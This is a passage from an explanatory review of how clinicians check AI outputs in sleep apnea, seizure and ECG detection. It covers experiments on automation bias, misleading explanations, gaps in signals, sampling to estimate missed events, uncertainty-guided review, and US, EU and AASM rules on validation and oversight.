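A follow-up, *M2EEG-VR* (Creed, Pampana and colleagues, 2026), combined sound with pictures in virtual reality. Twenty people, 16 of them with no experience of EEG, judged whether each of ten recordings contained a seizure. Half did, so guessing would give an average score of 5. Participants averaged 6.1 by eye, 5.5 by ear and 7.6 with both. However, everyone judged the recordings first by eye, then by ear, and then with both. By the last round they had already judged each recording twice, so practice could account for some or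 all of the improvement. The low score for sound alone, on recordings that experts had found clear, is another reason to doubt that the 2022 majority vote represents what one untrained listener can do.

### Checking a detector's events

In most hospitals, a clinician's task would be to go through a list of detected events and reject the false ones. *The Power of ECG in Semi-Automated Seizure Detection* measured this with a wearable device that records EEG from behind the ear. The detector found 90.5 percent of seizures but raised about 43 false alarms a day. Two readers then judged its detections, once with the EEG alone and once with the ECG and heart rate as well:

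| | Seizures found | False detections per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90.5% | 43 |
| Readers with EEG | 59.1% | 6.5 |
| Readers with EEG, ECG and heart rate | 62.2% | 2.4 |

The readers removed most of the false alarms, but also rejected about a third of the real seizures the detector had found. Showing readers extra signals beside the detections more than halved the remaining false alarms. The detections were the same with and without the extra signals, so this is direct evidence that a reader's accuracy depends on which signals a program displays next to its output.

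For ambulatory ECG, most of the recent evidence compares software with people. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, published in 2025, covers 14,606 recordings that lasted two weeks on average. An AI model and 167 technicians each labelled the recordings beat by beat, and panels of cardiologists judged a sample of the events. The model found 98.6 percent of critical rhythm disturbances and the technicians found 80.3 percent, but the model raised more false alarms (12 per 1,000 days of recording, compared with 5). These results strongly support using the model, but they do not show whether a cardiologist who can see its labels over time reads the recording better than one who receives only its conclusions. The review *Revolutionizing electrocardiography* reports that AI analysis was 25 percent faster than a conventional system, but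 that comparison also measures the effect of the software as a whole.

A trial of EEG recorders implanted under the skin should give better figures on how well clinicians do when they rely on marked events. According to its 2025 protocol, *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)*, clinicians will review recordings in which an algorithm and a technician have marked possible seizures. Researchers will compare the resulting monthly seizure counts, and those from patients' diaries, with the counts of experts who review the same recordings. The November 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* still lists reading time, the burden of false alerts and missed patterns among the things prospective studies of automated EEG need to test.

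## How can the display mislead the person checking it?

A clinician who checks a trace has to be willing to disagree with it. In experiments, clinicians often accept a machine's output even when the evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Some of the most direct tests of this bias use electrocardiograms (ECGs). Hospital ECG machines print a diagnosis next to a few seconds of heartbeats, so a doctor checking the printout has much the same task as one checking a single bar on a trace.

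### When the ECG machine is wrong

Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, gave 30 junior doctors in the Czech city of Brno the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round the doctors had no computer diagnosis. In another they had one diagnosis per ECG, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong half the time. In the last round they chose from four diagnoses, one of which was right. With a single diagnosis, they agreed with the computer this often:

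| | Cardiology trainees | Trainees in other specialties |
|---|---|---|
| Computer right | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Computer wrong | 30.7% | 42.3% |

*Automation bias in medicine* (2018), which appears to analyse the same 9,000 readings, reports that a wrong computer diagnosis cut accuracy by 43 percent among the cardiology trainees and by 59 percent among the others. The doctors' confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their readings. The correlation between the two was 0.21 without a computer diagnosis and fell to between 0.12 and 0.15 with a wrong one.

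Doctors in ordinary practice miss many of the errors in automated diagnoses. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 primary care patients in a Swedish region in whom ECG software had reported one of these two rhythm disturbances. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of those errors (40 percent) uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood-thinning treatment they didn't need.

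A wrong output can also affect treatment without changing how a doctor reads the signal. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, showed junior doctors the same ECG with or without a wrong computer reading. The two groups interpreted the ECG similarly, but 30 percent of those who saw the wrong reading recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10 percent of the others. In the same way, a sleep doctor might reject a third of the bars on a trace and still treat the patient according to the printed AHI.

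Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. A doctor who has found an apnea under each of the first ten bars may be just as trusting of the eleventh.

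*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, is closer to checking a trace because the AI marked a place on each scan. When the marks were false, inexperienced readers rated 23 percent of scans as clear, down from 63 percent. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as clear either way. Each of these figures comes from only 30 ratings, so a larger study is needed to test whether false marks really leave very experienced readers unaffected.

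A model's output can also bias a second look. In *Deep learning-based detection of focal cortical dysplasia in children*, experts re-examined places on brain scans where a model had reported a malformation. They identified two possible lesions only on this second look, but neither matched the clinical findings. The researchers suspect that the model's output swayed the experts. VOSA's output could similarly sway someone who sees it while deciding whether VOSA or the human scorer was right about a disputed apnea.

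### Attention drawn away from unmarked seconds

The 126 bars in the invented night last 20 seconds each, so together they cover only a tenth of it. A doctor who jumps from bar to bar never looks at the rest, where any events the model missed completely would be.

Checking only the bars can make the diagnosis less accurate than not checking at all, because the doctor can remove false events but can't add missed ones. Suppose the patient really had 126 events. The model missed 45 of them, about the same share that ApneaEye missed, and drew 45 false bars elsewhere, so its AHI of 18 is correct. The doctor then checks every bar and correctly rejects the 45 false ones. This lowers the AHI to 81 / 7 = 11.6, so a patient with moderate apnea is diagnosed with mild apnea.

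The nearest experimental evidence on neglect comes from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients in written cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause it, alone or together, and an AI gave each cause a score from 0 to 100. Every clinician first treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. For about half the clinicians, the program hid the wrong scores and stated that the model deferred to them. The results below cover only the causes whose scores the program had hidden or would have hidden:

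| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without need | Left untreated despite need |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Misleading score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Message in place of the score | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The last two columns are shares of the patients who didn't need the treatment and of those who did, respectively. Hiding the scores eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians apparently gave less thought to a cause when the AI gave no assessment of it, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that a missing assessment meant nothing.

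An unmarked second on a trace is one the model has classified as normal, so readers may neglect it even more. But deciding about one of three named diseases is quite unlike searching hours of signal, so the size of the effect could be very different.

### Edges that look exact

A bar that starts at 02:14:07 can make the time of a breathing change look more exact than it is, because smoothing, wide windows and training labels can all blur that time. In seizure detection, for example, a detector's apparent delay depends partly on when a person decided the seizure began. For *Single-channel seizure detection with clinical confirmation of seizure locations using CHB-MIT dataset*, neurologists re-marked the starts and ends of seizures in a public EEG collection, and the measured delay before detection fell by at least three seconds in six cases.

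The stroke-unit recordings used by Bernardini and colleagues had another source of error, because the researchers had to align the clocks of two devices. If the alignment was three seconds off on a given night, every label for that night would be shifted by three seconds in the same direction, and nothing on the trace would show it.

Timing errors of a few seconds matter when a rule depends on duration, though they rarely matter to someone who only wants to find the event. For example, an event must last at least 10 seconds to count towards the AHI. If each end of an 11-second bar could be off by two seconds, the true length could be anywhere from 7 to 15 seconds, so the event might not count. These errors also matter to a neurologist who wants to see where in the brain a seizure starts, because she may take the first marked second for the first second of the seizure.

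### Explanations for a faulty model

Developers often add saliency maps hoping that readers will notice when a model has responded to the wrong thing. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), which reports a randomised trial with written cases of respiratory failure and heatmaps of the chest X-ray as explanations. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone.

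The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* summarises the results. Clinicians made about 73 percent of diagnoses correctly by themselves. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also built biased models, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps didn't undo the loss. Clinicians still followed the models when the heatmaps showed evidence of the fault by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density.

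On these figures, a hospital would lose more than it gained if its model behaved like the biased models in more than about a fifth of cases.

An explanation that looks sensible can do further harm. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (*Fool Me Once?*, 2024) had 85 doctors and medical students judge 80 chest X-rays each, with AI advice that was right 70 percent of the time. In different rounds, the advice came alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation or with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. Wrong advice can still come with a largely correct explanation, such as a text that accurately describes a hazy patch in the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease.

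When the advice was wrong but the explanation was rated well, participants were 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI with the written explanation than without one. Saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when the map's quality didn't match the advice's, including when a poor map led people to reject correct advice. Explanations helped when good ones came with correct advice and poor ones came with wrong advice, most clearly when participants had both the map and the text.

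Participants liked the written explanations best, but these caused the most over-reliance. They also judged the model with saliency maps to be 17 percent less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that the type of explanation changed physicians' performance on chest X-rays and their trust in the AI, even when the physicians were unaware of the effect. If a clinician says a trace is helpful, that is therefore poor evidence that it improves her checking.

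Explanations can't help much when the model is already accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 percent accurate on their own, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when a saliency map was added. The gain from the saliency map was not statistically significant.

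### From X-rays to recordings

Clinicians checking per-second outputs will probably tend to accept the model's suggestion, since this tendency appears with printed ECGs, mammograms, brain scans and written cases. A plausible explanation, such as a map that highlights flat airflow for the invented movement detector, can probably mislead them too.

The effects may not be the same size in sleep scoring, where the reader makes many small decisions instead of one large one. Kayser and colleagues' participants spent about 40 seconds on an X-ray with a saliency map. At that pace, checking 126 bars would take 84 minutes, longer than the 71 minutes that Choo and colleagues measured for scoring a whole night by hand. A reader who hurries to save time has less chance to notice a false bar.

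A sleep technologist can check a bar against an explicit rule. If airflow falls by only half, the bar doesn't mark an apnea, whatever the model's score. Radiologists have no comparable rule for deciding whether a hazy patch on an X-ray is pneumonia. This may be one reason why the technologists in *World of ScoreCraft* lost only about three points of accuracy to wrong suggestions, far less than the radiologists lost on mammograms. The check is less reliable for hypopneas, which depend on smaller changes, and impossible when the screen doesn't show airflow.

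The displays in the image experiments also explain the model's diagnosis of a whole case, whereas a per-second trace mainly shows when the model responded. The experiments provide evidence about trust in displays, but none measures how readers use a timeline.

### Traces drawn over missing signals

A program can print a score for every second even if a sensor was off. In two of the 30 stroke patients studied by Bernardini and colleagues, 66 and 73 percent of the oxygen values were missing. The program filled each gap with the value −1 and kept a stretch of recording if at least half of either the heart signal or the oxygen signal was present. For most of those two nights, the network therefore scored breathing from the heart signal alone, but its output had the same form as when it had both signals.

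The effect on accuracy is hard to predict:

| Patient | Oxygen values missing | AHI from physicians | AHI from AIOSA | Share of disturbed seconds marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 66% | 28 | 33 | 68% |
| 28 | 73% | 13 | 8 | 18% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 73 | 39 | 43% |

AIOSA marked most of the disturbed seconds in patient 17, who was one of the seven patients used to choose its settings, but few in patient 28. It also missed more than half of the disturbed seconds in patient 30, whose oxygen signal was nearly complete. A reader can't tell from a blank stretch whether the model had good evidence of normal breathing or very little evidence either way. The problem is common outside sleep laboratories, where Almarshad and colleagues describe noise and missing samples as typical.

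The obvious remedy is to mark the stretches where a signal was missing. Shrivastava and colleagues already compute a record of the seconds when the nostrils were visible, as an input to ApneaEye's network. A program could draw that record as a strip under the trace, with a separate strip for each sensor. Missing stretches should look different from normal breathing, for example with grey hatching instead of white space.

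Marking the gaps would also expose errors in the AHI. Suppose a program finds 70 events in seven hours of sleep, for an AHI of 10, but marks nothing during two and a half hours when the sensors were off. Over the remaining four and a half hours the AHI is 15.6, which indicates moderate rather than mild apnea. That figure may also be wrong, because sensors often come loose when a patient is restless, and the missing hours may have been unlike the rest.

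### Rejecting correct output

Clinicians can also trust a display too little. In Novotny and colleagues' experiment, the doctors rejected 10 to 13 percent of the correct diagnoses. The readers of the behind-the-ear EEG recordings rejected about a third of the real seizures the detector had found.

In everyday practice, it is hard to tell whether physicians are right to disagree with the software. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* found that physicians changed about 30 percent of the computer's readings of 159,630 ECGs. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 25 percent, and those with 16 to 23 years' experience changed 42 percent. A change can introduce an error as well as remove one, so these rates don't measure accuracy. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, software misread about 39 percent of ECGs from 526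 patients. If the error rate was similar in the larger study, physicians changed too few readings, but the two studies covered different patients.

Frequent false alarms can also lead staff to respond slowly or switch the alarm off, a problem known as alarm fatigue. At the false-alarm rates measured for the Cork seizure detector, staff monitoring ten babies would hear about 86 false alarms a day with a threshold of 0.3 and about ten a day with the trial's threshold of 0.5. It is still unclear how many false alarms staff will tolerate before they ignore real ones.

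### Remedies and their evidence

**Reading before seeing the output.** Forming a view first may not be enough to keep a reader from being swayed by wrong output. In the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians read each case before the AI's scores appeared, and wrong scores still lowered their accuracy by 12 points. They didn't have to commit to an answer first, and requiring that might work better. The neurosurgeons did answer first and then improved with the AI, but no comparison group saw its predictions from the start. Reading a whole night first would also take up the time the software was supposed to save. A technologist could instead score 20 minutes unaided and compare the result with the trace, although this would need its own test.

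**Hiding unreliable output.** The same 2025 experiment tested hiding wrong scores. This recovered about five of the 12 lost points, but clinicians still missed more patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. The hiding was also unrealistically accurate because the researchers knew the right answers. The program hid every wrong score, and only about 11 percent of the scores it hid were correct. Real software would have to estimate which scores are wrong from signal quality or its own uncertainty. For recordings, it seems safer to label a hidden stretch "not assessed" and ask the reader to score it than to leave it blank.

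**Showing uncertainty.** Showing a number isn't enough, because the scores in that experiment already ranged from "unlikely" to "likely" and still misled clinicians. Offering alternatives may work better. The odds of a correct ECG reading were 1.4 times as high with no suggested diagnosis as with a single wrong one, 4.4 times as high with four diagnoses, and 10.9 times as high with a single correct one. This probably overstates the benefit of alternatives, since the list of four always contained the right answer and the doctors always saw that list in the last round. An apnea program could still label a doubtful stretch "hypopnea or movement" instead of drawing an ordinary bar. It could also fade the ends of a bar over the seconds in which the event might have started or stopped. Neither idea has been tested in a trial with sleep technologists.

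The evidence that training readers on known errors helps them catch new ones is only indirect. When the program hid its wrong scores, clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed 2 percentage points more of the patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. Clinicians new to such software missed 13 points more. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers hadn't designed the study to compare these groups. The mammogram experiment did the opposite of this training, starting readers with ten correct suggestions. A trial could instead start some readers on a set that includes the system's typical mistakes, such as breathing movements that a detector marks as seizures, and then compare how many new errors each group catches.

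## What does reviewing the outputs prove about the system?

A clinician who checks every bar on a trace learns how many are right, but not how many events the model missed. The same is true of a hospital that judges the system by how many bars its staff accepted, even if they checked thousands.

### Flagged events and missed events

Suppose a model flags 100 events in one night and a technologist confirms 90 of them. Its precision is 90 percent. Its sensitivity also depends on M, the number of real events it missed:

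$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{90}{90 + M}$$

Sensitivity is 90 percent if the model missed 10 events and 31 percent if it missed 200. In both cases, the technologist would see the same 100 bars and confirm the same 90. If she treats every unflagged stretch as normal, M is 0 and the formula gives a sensitivity of 100 percent, however poor the model is. Statisticians call this verification bias, and it can affect any test when researchers check mainly the positive results.

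To estimate M, someone has to read parts of the recording that the model left unflagged. Reading all of them would mean scoring most of the night again, but a random sample can set a limit. Suppose there are 400 unflagged minutes, and the technologist reads 60 of them, chosen at random, without finding a missed event. If a share p of the unflagged minutes contained a miss, the chance of drawing 60 clean ones would be about $(1-p)^{60}$. The upper 95 percent limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

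$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

So up to about 5 percent of the 400 unflagged minutes, or 20 minutes, could contain a missed event. If each of those 20 minutes held one, sensitivity would be 90/110, or 82 percent. The clean sample makes 200 misses very unlikely, but it is compatible with 10 or 20.

If the technologist instead found misses in three of the 60 minutes, the best estimate would be 20 minutes with misses in the whole night, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 56. If each of those minutes contained one miss, sensitivity could be from 62 to 96 percent.

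Reading the 60 minutes would take about nine minutes at the speed Choo and colleagues measured for scoring by hand. Halving the limit would roughly double the reading time. That is a lot to add to every patient's review, but a hospital could do it for a sample of patients.

The minutes must be scattered through the night, because a single continuous hour might fall while the patient was lying on her side, when many people breathe better. The technologist also needs to see the signal before and after each minute, and needs a rule for events that fall only partly within it, such as assigning each event to the minute when it starts.

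### Reading without the trace

A random sample determines which stretches to read, but because of automation bias, a reader who has seen the trace is still not an independent reference. In *World of ScoreCraft*, Holm and colleagues found that technologists scoring a standard PSG spent 0.3 seconds longer on epochs with wrong suggestions than on those with correct ones. They may often have sensed something was wrong, but their accuracy still fell.

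This bias makes a system look better than it is. Suppose 80 of 100 bars mark real events, and the reviewer accepts a quarter of the 20 false ones because the model has already marked them. She will report a precision of 85 percent instead of 80. If she also overlooks half of the missed events because the trace is blank there, her estimate of M will be half what it should be.

Blinded re-scoring removes this influence. The scorer sees only the recorded signals, not the trace, the model's diagnosis or anyone else's marks. A hospital could test a sample by shuffling flagged and unflagged stretches together so that the scorer can't tell which is which.

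Strøm, Skjærbæk and colleagues (2026), in *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder*, used blinded re-scoring to examine nights on which U-Sleep, the sleep-staging network, disagreed with the original human scorer. They had trained it further on patients with Parkinson's disease, patients with a sleep disorder that often precedes it, and people with neither condition. They then gave 31 recordings to a second scorer, who saw neither the model's output nor the original scoring. They had chosen 21 of these because kappa between the model and the original scorer was below 0.6:

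| Pair | Mean kappa, all 31 recordings | Mean kappa, the 21 with low agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original scorer and model | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Original scorer and second scorer | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Second scorer and model | 0.58 | 0.55 |

On the 21 recordings, a second trained scorer disagreed with the original scorer about as much as the model did, so the model's disagreements alone don't show that it failed. The second scoring doesn't establish who was right, and recordings chosen for low agreement aren't typical.

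On the other ten recordings, the model agreed with the original scorer better than the second scorer did (kappa 0.75 versus 0.64). The gap was widest for deep sleep, where the F1 score was 0.81 for the model and 0.52 for the second scorer. The model was trained on scoring from the same research centres, so it may have learned those scorers' habits. If so, its agreement with the original scorer overstates how well it would agree with scorers elsewhere.

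### Reviewing where the model is unsure

In the gaps-only review by Holm and colleagues, technologists checked only the stretches where a model was unsure. Researchers with the University Hospital in Bern tested the same idea on a much larger scale. They trained U-Sleep on 19,578 recordings from 13 public collections, then adapted and tested it on different parts of a further 8,832 recordings from the hospital. The hospital recordings covered ages 0 to 91 and a wide range of sleep disorders.

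A small extra network estimated how much probability U-Sleep had given to the sleep stage a physician would choose. If U-Sleep gives N2 a probability of 0.7 and N1 a probability of 0.2, and the physician chooses N1, the correct estimate is 0.2. The extra network has to make this estimate without knowing the physician's choice. Epochs with low estimates are sent for review.

The researchers calculated how many epochs a physician would have to review to raise kappa to 0.9:

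| Who scored the test recordings | Kappa without review | Share of epochs to review |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 physicians whose scoring was also in the training data | 0.76 | 25.6% |
| A senior physician new to the model | 0.79 | 18.8% |
| Another senior physician new to the model | 0.74 | 29.0% |

For the recordings in the first row, achieving the same gain with randomly chosen epochs would require reviewing nearly 60 percent of them, so the uncertainty estimates clearly help. They are much less efficient at finding nearly all the errors, since catching 90 percent of the disagreements required reviewing 45 to 50 percent of epochs.

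These figures come from a simulation in which a program, rather than a physician, corrected the uncertain epochs. It replaced the model's label with the one given by the physician who had originally scored the recording, so every correction was bound to raise agreement with that physician. All the test recordings also came from the same hospital. Only the scoring style of the two senior physicians was unfamiliar, so the results don't show how much review a new hospital with different equipment would need.

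Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, had a technologist do the review. Their program staged sleep from a single EEG channel on 20 nights and measured its uncertainty about each epoch by the entropy of its five stage probabilities:

$$S = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The entropy S is 0 when one stage has all the probability, 1 when two stages have half each, and 2.32 when all five are equally likely. The technologist reviewed every epoch with an entropy above 1, seeing all the PSG channels but not the program's label. These epochs made up 18 to 81 percent of a night. The review took about 27 minutes a night on average, 60 percent less than full manual scoring.

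The abstract reports that this raised kappa by an average of 0.28, but that gain assumes perfect corrections. The results for each patient allow a comparison with the real review:

| Scoring | Mean kappa over the 20 nights |
|---|---|
| Program alone | 0.55 |
| After the technologist's review | 0.54 |
| After review only of choices that matter clinically, such as REM or deep sleep | 0.64 |
| If every uncertain epoch took its reference label | 0.83 |

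The real review took less time than manual scoring, but on average the reviewed scores agreed with the reference no better than the program's own scores did. Agreement rose on 11 nights and fell on seven. In one patient with severe apnea, it dropped from 0.55 to 0.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that human scorers were uncertain about the same epochs as the program. If so, uncertainty-guided review directs scorers to the epochs where their own scores are least reliable as a reference.

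Most of this work concerns sleep stages, but review may be more useful for other parts of the scoring. Choo and colleagues found that when experts reviewed automatic scoring, a thorough review of the sleep stages added little. They expect more benefit from reviewing arousals, hypopneas and the types of apnea.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Reviewing only the uncertain stretches can't correct errors in the stretches that the model rates as certain, because the reader never sees them. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the program's accuracy on epochs rated as certain was 90 percent for N2, but only 65 percent for deep sleep and 60 percent for N1. Because of these errors, even perfect review of the uncertain epochs left kappa at 0.83 rather than 1.

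Sometimes a model is uncertain just before and after a confident error. In one night from the Bern study, the model confidently gave the wrong stage for a short period about an hour and three-quarters into the recording, but its confidence was low on either side. A physician checking those uncertain stretches might notice the error between them. If a model misses an isolated seizure and confidently labels a long stretch of EEG around it as normal, there is no nearby uncertainty to prompt a check.

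Seizure detectors can be confident when they are wrong. Borovac, Runarsson and colleagues, in *Calibration of Automatic Seizure Detection Algorithms*, tested a network on newborns and adults and found it overconfident, particularly when it labelled seizures as normal activity. The version for newborns was almost completely confident about 93 percent of segments, so a clinician who reviewed only the uncertain segments would have missed any errors in the rest.

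Borovac and colleagues improved the detector's calibration with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and averages the results. The expected calibration error fell from 4.9 to 1.1 percent for newborns and from 4.0 to 2.1 percent for adults. In an example recording of one newborn, the improved detector clearly found three of the seven seizures that all three experts had marked. A reader could quickly find two more by checking the uncertain stretches, but might still miss the other two. They also caution that dropout may work less well when patients or equipment differ from those in the training data.

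A hospital can combine uncertainty-guided review with random sampling. Suppose 50 of the 400 unflagged minutes have middling scores. The technologist reads all 50 and finds misses in six. She then reads 60 of the 350 confidently normal minutes, chosen at random, and finds none. Up to about 17 of those 350 could still contain a miss, so the night has between six and about 23 minutes with missed events. With uncertainty-guided review alone, she would have found the same six but could not have estimated how many remained.

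### From one patient to many hospitals

Reviewing a patient's trace may give a doctor good reason to accept, correct or reject that patient's diagnosis, but validating the system means measuring how often it is wrong across the patients, hospitals and devices it will be used with. For that, the number of patients matters more than the number of events, because errors cluster within patients.

Suppose a hospital has independent experts score 50 complete nights and finds that the system put no patient in a badly wrong severity class. The true rate of such errors could still be as high as 6 percent among similar patients recorded with the same equipment. If only five of the 50 patients have Parkinson's disease, the rate for people with that disease could be as high as 45 percent. A reassuring overall result can therefore provide almost no evidence about a small group.

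Strøm and colleagues tested their adapted model at the two research centres that had supplied its additional training data. Average kappa there was 0.74, and overall agreement did not differ significantly between patients and controls. At a Danish sleep clinic that had supplied none of this data, average kappa was 0.64. Median kappa at the clinic was 0.75 in patients without a neurodegenerative disease, but between 0.59 and 0.65 in the groups with Parkinson's disease or the related sleep disorder. Testing only at the research centres would not have revealed this gap. Disease may not fully explain the gap, since the comparison patients were also younger and had milder apnea.

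Routine checks can still reveal some problems. If staff usually accept 90 percent of bars and this falls to 70 percent after a change of sensor, the new sensor may be causing false detections. But a steady acceptance rate is only weak evidence that the system still works well, because it could stay at 90 percent while sensitivity fell from 90 to 31 percent, as in the example of 100 flagged events. To notice that change, the hospital would have to repeat the random sampling of unflagged minutes after each major update.

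### What regulators require in the United States

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 29 January. Software must pass four separate tests to qualify. The FDA applies them to a program that diagnoses sleep apnea from breathing patterns, with these results:

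| Test for exemption | Apnea program |
|---|---|
| Does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system | Fails |
| Displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis in the patient's record | Fails |
| Supports a clinician with recommendations, without giving a specific diagnosis | Fails |
| Lets the clinician independently review the basis for the recommendations | Assumed to pass |

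The last row follows from the FDA's instruction to assume that an example meets any test it doesn't mention. Even if clinicians can review how the program reached its result, it is a medical device because it analyses a physiological signal. A developer therefore can't avoid regulation by adding a per-second trace.

A trace alone might not be enough to pass the review test. The FDA recommends that developers also describe the intended patients, how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software alert the clinician to missing or corrupted inputs. The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the test, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review. A bedside seizure alarm would probably fail for that reason, even if the clinician could open the EEG with one click.

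Researchers also lack standard methods for assessing explanation techniques, and the best role for AI alongside clinicians remains unclear, according to *Advancements, challenges, and prospects of explainable AI in sleep disordered breathing* (Lisik, Dinh and Zou, 2026).

### What the EU AI Act will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the systems' capacities and limits, monitor them for anomalies and unexpected performance, and remain aware of automation bias.

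A trace could help with some of this, particularly if it shows where signals were missing. But the oversight duties concern what people must be able to do, and set no minimum share of errors they must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal paper, examines how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. It also argues that, by focusing on providers, the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning in a manual might make a technologist aware of automation bias without making her any better at rejecting false bars.

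These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, changed the Act's timetable. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to AI in products such as these from 2 August 2028. The industry body MedTech Europe had wanted existing device law to cover these products instead, but reported in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that medical technologies would remain subject to the high-risk requirements. Technical standards for meeting those requirements are also late, and by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared.

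### Certification by sleep specialists

In the United States, a company can bring an autoscoring program to market through the FDA's 510(k) process by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device. In *Autoscoring Certification Program*, the AASM argues that this process focuses on comparison rather than validation, and that companies tend to rely on their own data, which can include small samples and routine cases. The AASM now offers its own certification to supplement the FDA process.

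The programme grew out of a sleep-staging pilot that began in 2023, for which the AASM had 11 experts score more than 100 records from many institutions. The AASM planned to run each company's software on an AASM computer while the company watched by video, then compare the results with the experts' scoring. This kind of test avoids the main problems with checking flagged events. The experts score whole records, so events the software misses count against it, and they score by hand, so the software's marks can't influence them.

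The full programme uses more than 140 PSGs from accredited sleep centres and a panel of 14 technologists. It covers sleep stages, arousals, breathing events and leg movements. Certificates last three years. EnsoSleep 8.3 is the only software listed with full certification so far, which it received in October 2026.

The certificate covers software for adult PSGs recorded in a laboratory. A hospital that wants to use the software for children or for home recordings would need separate evidence from those patients and devices.
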